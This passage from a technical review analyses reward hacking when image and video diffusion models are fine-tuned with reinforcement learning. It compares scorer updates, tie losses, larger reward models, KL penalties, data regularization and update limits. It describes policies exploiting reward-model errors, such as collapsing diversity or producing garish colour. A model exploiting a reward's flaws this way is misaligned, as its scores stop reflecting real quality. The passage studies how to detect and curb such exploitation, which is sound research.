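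The evaluators preferred Adv-GRPO's pictures to those of the original Stable Diffusion 3 for aesthetics in 73% of comparisons, but rated Adv-GRPO's image quality lower. Mao and colleagues conclude that some of PickScore's bias remains.

For text rendering, Adv-GRPO's pictures beat Flow-GRPO's on aesthetics in 85% of comparisons, with the same text accuracy of 0.91. Text-recognition software can't be trained in this way, so the reward was instead a weighted sum of text accuracy and CLIP similarity to a reference picture. The result is therefore evidence for adding a scorer, not for updating one.

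Mao and colleagues also replaced the preference model with DINOv2, a network that turns pictures into general visual features. They kept the network fixed and trained a small classifier to recognise the references from features of the whole picture and of randomly chosen patches. On aesthetics, people preferred the trained policy's pictures to the original model's in 72% of comparisons, and alignment and quality also improved. In separate runs on text-rendering and GenEval prompts, text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69 and the GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.69, although neither score was used as a reward. The method also beat ordinary fine-tuning on quality and aesthetics in more than 70% of comparisons, so its advantage doesn't come only from access to better pictures.

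Updating both models creates a risk that they drift together. The scorer can use any difference between the two sets of pictures to tell them apart, such as sharpness or a feature typical of Qwen-Image's pictures, and the policy will learn to imitate it. When Mao and colleagues supplied anime references, the policy learned to draw anime. They present this as a useful application, but it also shows that the reward is only as good as the reference pictures. Because the scorer changes during training, a rising score doesn't necessarily mean progress, which can only be confirmed with a fixed measure or human judges.

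In an appendix, the policy's pictures score higher than the references throughout training, which the main text treats as a sign of possible reward hacking. The appendix doesn't specify which scorer was used. If it was the updated one, it never learned to score the references above the policy's pictures. If it was the original PickScore, the results show only that the policy still scores well on a measure known to be biased.

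### Pass-or-fail labels for video

Better labels can improve a scorer before training begins. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) asked annotators whether a single clip passed or failed on physical plausibility, deformed subjects or agreement with the prompt. Agreement among five annotators was 77% on this simpler task, compared with 55% when they compared two clips. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was also higher (0.49 compared with 0.35), though both values are modest.

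Lian and colleagues train the scorer by pairing any clip that passed with any that failed, even if the prompts differ. This uses every label, including those from prompts with only one clip. It also lets the scorer gain accuracy by learning which subjects usually fail. A gymnast is harder to generate than a landscape, for example, but knowing this doesn't help in GRPO, which compares only clips for the same prompt.

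The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss places no limit on score differences between clips that passed, so a clip with some irrelevant feature can score far above other good ones. Lian and colleagues therefore add pairs of passing clips and treat them as ties, with the loss

$$-\tfrac12\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta r}}-\tfrac12\log\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta r}},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference between their scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

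Suppose two failing clips in a group score 0 and two passing clips score 2 and 6. GRPO gives them advantages of −0.82, −0.82, 0 and 1.63, so one passing clip is not reinforced. If the tie loss moves the passing scores to 3.9 and 4.1, the advantages become −1.00, −1.00, 0.95 and 1.05. This benefit depends on having failures in the group. If all four clips pass, GRPO scales the small remaining differences up to full-size advantages. The tie loss should therefore help less as the policy improves and failures become rarer.

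Lian and colleagues used DanceGRPO to train HunyuanVideo against several versions of their scorer. They judged the results with VBench2's human-fidelity score and VideoReward's motion-quality score, neither of which was a reward in these runs. One version of the scorer had an added cross-entropy loss that trained it to classify each clip as a pass or a fail.

| Scorer's training loss | Scorer's accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
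|---|---|---|---|
| No scorer (original HunyuanVideo) | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Bradley–Terry | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Bradley–Terry with ties | 78.5% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| Bradley–Terry with ties and cross-entropy | 78.3% | 0.883 | 0.115 |

The three scorers are within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, yet they led to clearly different policies. A developer comparing them on fixed data would have had almost no basis for choosing one. The results come from single runs judged by other models, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

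Lian and colleagues attribute the weaker result with cross-entropy to a smaller gap between the scores of good and bad clips, 2.97 instead of 3.72. This can't be the full explanation, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which would cancel out a uniform shrinking. The relative spacing of the scores within a group must have changed too.

The comparison also provides little evidence about reward hacking, because even the policy trained with the plain Bradley–Terry scorer improved on the original generator by both measures. The tie loss only added to that improvement. Neither measure checks how much movement remains, so a policy could score well by producing nearly still clips, which are unlikely to break the laws of physics or show deformed people.

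Lian and colleagues also trained the same generator directly on VideoReward's motion score, which rose to only 0.161. When they trained it on their own scorer instead, VideoReward's motion score rose to 0.330. A noisy reward can evidently be harder to optimise than a better reward that measures something related.

### Larger scorers

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *RewardDance* that large scorers resist reward hacking. They built scorers with 1 to 26 billion parameters from the vision-language model InternVL. Each scorer receives a prompt, a new picture and a reference picture, and is asked whether the new picture is better. The reward is the scorer's probability of answering "yes". Pref-GRPO also compares pictures in pairs, but RewardDance always uses a reference chosen from the best pictures the generator made before training.

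They trained the image generators FLUX and Seedream 3.0 with ReFL, which backpropagates through the scorer. The alignment scores in the table (out of 100) come from people who checked whether the pictures contained the main elements of their prompts. The accuracy columns show how often each scorer agreed with human preferences, first on held-out pairs from its own dataset and then on pairs from other datasets.

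| Scorer size | Accuracy, own dataset | Accuracy, other datasets | FLUX alignment | Seedream alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scorer | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Larger scorers generally produced policies that followed prompts better, especially with Seedream. A scorer's accuracy on its own dataset poorly predicted how well the policy would follow prompts. The 4-billion-parameter scorer was less accurate on that dataset than the 2-billion one but raised Seedream's alignment by four more points. Accuracy on other datasets was a better predictor, though the 4- and 8-billion scorers were equally accurate on those datasets and still gave different results.

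The claim about reward hacking rests on a different measurement, the variance of the rewards late in training. The rewards varied widely with the 26-billion-parameter scorer but hardly at all with the smallest scorers. Wu and colleagues take high variance as a sign that the policy is still exploring, and low variance as a sign that it has collapsed onto uniform, high-scoring pictures.

Low reward variance can have causes other than collapse. The reward is a probability, so if its mean is $m$, its variance is at most $m(1-m)$, which is 0.25 at a mean of 0.5 but only 0.0475 at 0.95. A small scorer that readily answers "yes" would therefore give rewards with little variance even if the pictures were diverse. High variance could also come from a scorer whose judgments are erratic. Measuring the similarity of pictures made for the same prompt would test for collapse directly.

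RewardDance also claims that using the "yes" answer as the reward, which it calls generative reward modelling, resists reward hacking better than a separate output layer that predicts a number. At 2 billion parameters, the evidence is again reward variance. At 8 billion, switching to the "yes" answer raised alignment by only 0.8 points for FLUX and 0.3 for Seedream, and adding the reference picture raised it by a further 1.4 and 0.6 points, respectively.

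Larger reward models plausibly help somewhat, since in Gao and colleagues' text experiments the gold score declined more gently when the proxy reward model was larger. RewardDance has no equivalent gold-score curve. Its human evaluations of images cover agreement with the prompt, which the scorer was mainly trained to judge, but don't test for garish colour or repeated faces. All the training used backpropagation, so it is also unclear whether a 26-billion-parameter scorer would resist hacking under PPO or GRPO.

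## Limiting how far the policy moves

Developers who can't improve a reward model can still limit how far training moves the policy. The standard tool is the KL penalty, which lowers the objective as the policy diverges from the reference model. Later methods apply the penalty only to selected images, compare the policy with real data instead of the reference model, or restrict the size of each update. All of these methods can work against reward model errors that nobody predicted, but they don't correct them.

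### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues tested the KL penalty in the Flow-GRPO experiments. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each of three rewards, with and without the penalty, using a $\beta$ of 0.04 for GenEval and text accuracy and 0.01 for PickScore. They then scored the images each policy generated from DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts. The table's third column gives the training reward on each task's own test prompts, and the later columns give DrawBench scores.

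| Training reward | KL penalty | Reward reached | DeQA | LAION aesthetic | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
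| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

Both GenEval runs rose from 0.63 to 0.95, so a difference in reward can't explain the difference in quality between them. Without the penalty, ImageReward halved and DeQA, which responds to distortion and damaged texture, fell by 1.3 points. With the penalty, DeQA barely changed and ImageReward rose above the original model's score. The text runs show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

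The penalty probably reduced reward so little because GenEval's object detector hardly responds to noise or blur. A policy can drift towards noisy pictures without gaining or losing reward, and the penalty discourages that drift. The penalised runs did take longer to reach the same reward, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts still led to reward hacking.

### Judges that resemble the reward

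Without the penalty, the pictures in the PickScore runs converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. Liu and colleagues show this with sample pictures but give no diversity score. The quality scores in their table changed only slightly when the penalty was removed, and the LAION score was higher without it. They suggest that quality appeared unaffected because PickScore overlaps with the metrics they used to evaluate quality.

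Such overlap can hide a loss of quality. Suppose the training reward is $r=q+e$ and the held-out score is $h=q+f$, where $q$ is true quality and $e$ and $f$ are the scorers' errors. Training lowers $q$ by 0.1 and raises $e$ by 0.5. If the held-out scorer shares half of the reward model's error, $h$ rises by $-0.1+0.25=0.15$, and the policy seems to have improved. A scorer with unrelated errors would show the fall of 0.1. Averaging ten scorers doesn't help if they all share the same half of the error.

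ImageReward and UnifiedReward learned from human preferences, as PickScore did, so they probably share some of its errors. They are more useful for evaluating the GenEval runs, because an object detector's errors have little to do with human preferences. Shared errors can't fully explain why the metrics didn't detect the collapse in diversity, though, because every metric in the table scores one image at a time.

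An independent evaluation therefore needs at least one measure that was not trained on similar votes, and one that compares several pictures for the same prompt. Evaluators should also check that each measure responds to the suspected fault by scoring pictures with and without it. Human judges don't share a scorer's particular errors, but they too must see several pictures per prompt to notice a loss of variety.

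### Penalising only doubtful scores

An ordinary KL penalty applies to good and bad pictures alike. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply it only where the reward seems unreliable. They compare a picture's rank under the training reward $r$ with its rank under $K$ other scorers:

$$U(x_i)=w\big(r(x_i)\big)-\frac1K\sum_{n=1}^{K}w\big(\hat r_n(x_i)\big).$$

Here $w$ is the share of the batch that the picture outscores, and $\hat r_n$ are the other scorers, in this case the LAION predictor and ImageReward. If a picture outscores 90% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% and 30% on the other two, its uncertainty $U$ is 0.65. The KL penalty initially applies only to the 10% of pictures with the highest uncertainty. That share grows or shrinks by a tenth when average uncertainty moves outside its range over the previous 20 rounds.

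GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current policy every 100 steps, or sooner if the KL divergence exceeds 0.0001. This prevents an outdated reference from slowing progress, but it also removes any fixed limit on total drift. Because KL grows with the square of the distance between predictions, a policy that moved equally far in the same direction during each of 20 intervals would end with a KL from its starting point 400 times that of a single interval.

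A third component multiplies each positive advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with features from the DINOv3 network. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with these changes. The table leaves out the LAION and ImageReward scores because GARDO uses both scorers during training, so they are not truly held out.

| Training reward | Method | Reward reached | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
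|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text accuracy, 600 steps | No penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| Text accuracy, 600 steps | Ordinary penalty | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Text accuracy, 600 steps | GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| GenEval, 2,000 steps | No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GenEval, 2,000 steps | Ordinary penalty | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
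| GenEval, 2,000 steps | GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

For text accuracy, GARDO learned almost as fast as the run without a penalty and kept the original model's quality. For GenEval, it prevented most of the drop in HPSv3. The ordinary penalty gave the best HPSv3 score, but that policy had made less progress on GenEval. Liu and colleagues' penalised run eventually reached 0.95 on GenEval, so the comparison mainly shows that GARDO is faster.

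It is less clear which of GARDO's components is responsible for its results. Without the diversity component, its HPSv3 on GenEval was 8.61, but no run separates the effect of the selective penalty from that of the moving reference model. Penalising a random 10% of pictures would show whether the uncertainty formula matters. Besides rewarding variety, the diversity component may weaken positive advantages relative to negative ones. Distances between pictures of the same prompt average about 0.2 on this scale, so the published formula would shrink most positive advantages to a fifth or less of their size and leave negative ones unchanged.

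He and colleagues also tried removing the standard deviation from GRPO's advantage, which would reduce the "illusory advantage" that near-ties in reward create. HPSv3 scores rose only from 6.73 to 6.91 on GenEval and from 8.11 to 8.32 on text accuracy, so near-ties seem to explain little of the damage in these runs.

The uncertainty formula relies on the other scorers disagreeing with the reward. If a policy trained on HPS makes its pictures more colourful and the other scorers also prefer them that way, $U$ stays low and the penalty doesn't apply.

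### Anchoring the policy to real data

The usual KL penalty averages over the policy's own pictures. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, average over a fixed dataset instead. Their method, DDRL, uses what researchers call the forward KL, while the usual penalty is the reverse KL:

$$\text{reverse: }\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\Big],\qquad \text{forward: }\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}\Big[\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)}{\pi(x)}\Big].$$

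Only the term $-\log\pi(x)$ in the forward KL depends on the policy. Nobody can compute it exactly for a diffusion model, but the ordinary training loss, suitably weighted, provides an upper bound. DDRL therefore combines reinforcement learning with continued training on data. For a flow-matching model, the objective has the form

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,c)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}\big[\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(x_1-x_0)\rVert^2\big].$$

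The data can be real pictures or clips, or samples from the original model. Real data has the advantage of not preserving the original model's malformed hands.

The two divergences penalise different failures, and the forward KL is much better at preserving variety. Suppose that half of the elephants in both the data and the reference model's images face the front, while the other half face sideways. If 99% of the policy's elephants face the front, the reverse KL is 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61. If side views disappear entirely, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, but the forward KL becomes infinite.

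The forward KL is worse than the reverse KL at preventing new kinds of output. If half of the policy's pictures show a fault that never occurs in the data, and the rest match the data, the forward KL is only 0.69. The reverse KL would be about 6.2 if the reference model made such pictures once in a million. *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (2022) shows a related problem in a small example, where a policy trained with the forward KL covered the data but often chose actions outside it. By contrast, *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024) found that the forward KL worked better for diffusion policies on simulated robot and locomotion tasks. Neither result involves a visual reward model.

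Ye and colleagues tested DDRL in unusually large experiments, which used over a million GPU hours and included a large-scale human evaluation of generated video. They report that people preferred DDRL's videos to those from the methods they compared it with, which is stronger evidence than another preference model's score. In a separate comparison, they skipped the usual round of supervised fine-tuning and started DDRL from the pretrained model. It reached a similarly high VideoReward score and nearly the same diffusion loss (0.119 compared with 0.121), so the data term can apparently replace supervised fine-tuning.

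*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) keeps the reverse KL penalty but adds a second penalty that directly compares the distributions of finished pictures. The paper points out that the reverse KL penalty constrains the denoising steps, not the distribution of finished pictures. It would therefore still count a difference between two policies that produce the same pictures through different steps.

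### Limiting each update by its divergence

PPO's clip limits each update using a noisy importance ratio. If an update produces a KL divergence of 0.01 at one denoising step, the logarithm of the ratio has a mean of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.14. Whether the clip applies depends mostly on the noise. GRPO-Guard recentres the ratio, but Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, replace the clip with an exact measure of the change:

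$$D_t=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\mathrm{old}}-\mu_\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\mu_{\mathrm{old}}$ and $\mu_\theta$ are the means that the old and new policies predict for the next picture, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the sampler's noise. Flow-DPPO ignores a step's contribution to the update if $D_t$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$ and the update would move the policy further from the old one. Like PPO's clip, it always allows updates that bring the policy back toward the old one. Training collapsed when Ping and colleagues removed this exception.

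In experiments comparing Flow-DPPO with Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard, several generators were trained on GenEval2, a newer test of objects, counts and positions. When GenEval2 was the only reward, PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP scores on separate prompts rose at first under every method and then fell as training continued, though they fell less with Flow-DPPO. On a 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 generator, Flow-DPPO's final KL divergence from the original model was 0.00017, compared with 0.00077 for Flow-GRPO and 0.00107 for GRPO-Guard.

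Flow-DPPO had lower divergence than the matching baseline in nine of ten comparisons across two generators, two samplers and several reward settings. The exception was the FLUX.2 generator with the CPS sampler, where divergence ended at 0.00068 with Flow-DPPO and 0.00024 with ordinary clipping. Flow-DPPO's threshold doesn't by itself guarantee lower divergence, since many small updates can still add up.

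Flow-DPPO also gave higher rewards. When Ping and colleagues combined several rewards on the FLUX.2 generator, Flow-DPPO scored 57.7 on GenEval2, compared with 46.8 for Flow-GRPO and 49.0 for GRPO-Guard. PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP were apparently among the rewards in these runs, so their higher scores on other prompts show that training generalised but are weak evidence against hacking.

### When to stop

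Because held-out scores rise and then fall, a developer could use them to decide when to stop training, although Ping and colleagues don't propose this. The developer would score the policy at regular intervals, save the checkpoint with the best held-out score, and stop after several evaluations without improvement. The developer should then evaluate the chosen checkpoint with a second measure, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the policy's performance.

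The rule works only if the held-out score responds to the fault. In the PickScore runs, the quality scores gave no reason to stop as the pictures lost variety. A developer should also track the average distance between pictures for the same prompt and look at samples from each checkpoint. GARDO's uncertainty score could also give warning if the training reward and the other scorers increasingly disagree. Results for individual prompts matter too, since an average can hide a few prompts on which the policy is failing.

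KL divergence is easier to monitor, but Gao and colleagues' results show that no single value is the right stopping point in every setting. In CriticHack, wrong-object failures became more common as KL distance grew, and in one study every checkpoint's failure rate was already above the initial rate.

Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty achieves anything that stopping early doesn't. In Gao and colleagues' text experiments, the two had the same effect. In Liu and colleagues' training curves for images, however, the penalised policy reached the full reward without losing quality. The type of reward may explain the disagreement. With GenEval, much of the damage is unrelated to raising the reward, so a penalty can prevent it without holding the reward down. When the reward model gives higher scores to the fault, as HPS does with strong colour, reward and damage rise together, and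 a penalty may achieve little more than stopping early.

### Slower exploitation and blocked improvement

A KL penalty never reverses the reward model's ranking. In the handbag example, where HPS scores the flawed picture higher, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers the ratio of flawed to clean pictures from 1.9 to 1.06, but no value of $\beta$ brings it below 1.

The penalty also restrains good changes as much as bad ones. Raising the share of pictures with a given feature from 1% to 90% takes a KL divergence of at least 3.8, whether that feature is a correct response to a difficult prompt or a fault. He and colleagues measured this effect by training policies to draw one to nine objects and then asking for ten, which the original model almost never drew correctly.

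| Method | Accuracy, 1–9 objects | Accuracy, 10 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, $\beta=0.04$ | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| GRPO, $\beta=0.01$ | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 |

*Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise argues that the direction of the change matters, so limiting drift is not enough. Its method tries to preserve the part of each update that agrees with classifier-free guidance, the mechanism that strengthens a prompt's influence during sampling. Even before reinforcement learning, guidance raised the GenEval score of the generator Z-Image from 0.258 to 0.667.

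Defenders of the penalty can argue that it mainly slows training. All the counting policies trained for the same 2,000 steps, and Liu and colleagues' penalised run matched the unpenalised one on GenEval when it trained for longer. Their policy also improved at tasks it had not practised. Its accuracy at drawing five or six objects rose from 0.13 to 0.48 after it trained on two to four. Merely slowing exploitation can be worthwhile if training stops while the policy is still better than the original.

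### Heavy-tailed scoring errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) raises a more fundamental objection, proving that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme scores are rare but not exponentially rare. Formally, $e^{ax}\Pr(r>x)$ grows without limit as $x$ increases, for every $a>0$. The proof constructs a policy that copies the reference model almost all the time but produces very high-scoring outputs slightly more often than the reference model does.

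Suppose that the probability of a score above $x$ is $1/x^3$, for $x$ of at least 1. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs and average 1,500. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the mean score by about 15, at a KL of 0.15. Scores above a million are far rarer and average 1.5 million. Producing them once in 100,000 outputs also raises the mean by about 15, but at a KL of only 0.0003. If these scores are errors, the higher mean is not a real improvement, and the KL penalty for it is tiny. The chi-squared divergence in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound instead rises from about 100,000 in the first case to 100 million in the second.

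The theorem covers any process in which each action fully determines the next state and only the final state earns a reward. Denoising fits this description, so the theorem would apply to an image generator with a heavy-tailed reward. There is no direct evidence that visual reward models have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two language reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with extreme scores, but outputting the highest-scoring example 1% of the time would have raised the mean reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

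Many visual rewards can't, strictly speaking, have heavy tails, because their scores are bounded. PickScore is a scaled similarity with a fixed maximum, and GenEval, text accuracy and the probability of a "yes" can't exceed 1. GRPO adds some protection by dividing by the group's standard deviation, so in a group of 24 no picture can have an advantage above $\sqrt{23}\approx4.8$, however extreme its score. The policy would also have to sample one of these rare outputs before training could reinforce it. Kwa and colleagues note that their construction is only one possible outcome and that the result depends on training.

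However, light tails alone do not make a penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that reducing $\beta$ improves the true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent, both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit. They suspect that quality declined in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the error and the true value were not independent. Image rewards plausibly violate independence too. Stronger colour raises HPS's error and, beyond some point, makes the picture worse, so the highest scores can go to pictures that people like less.
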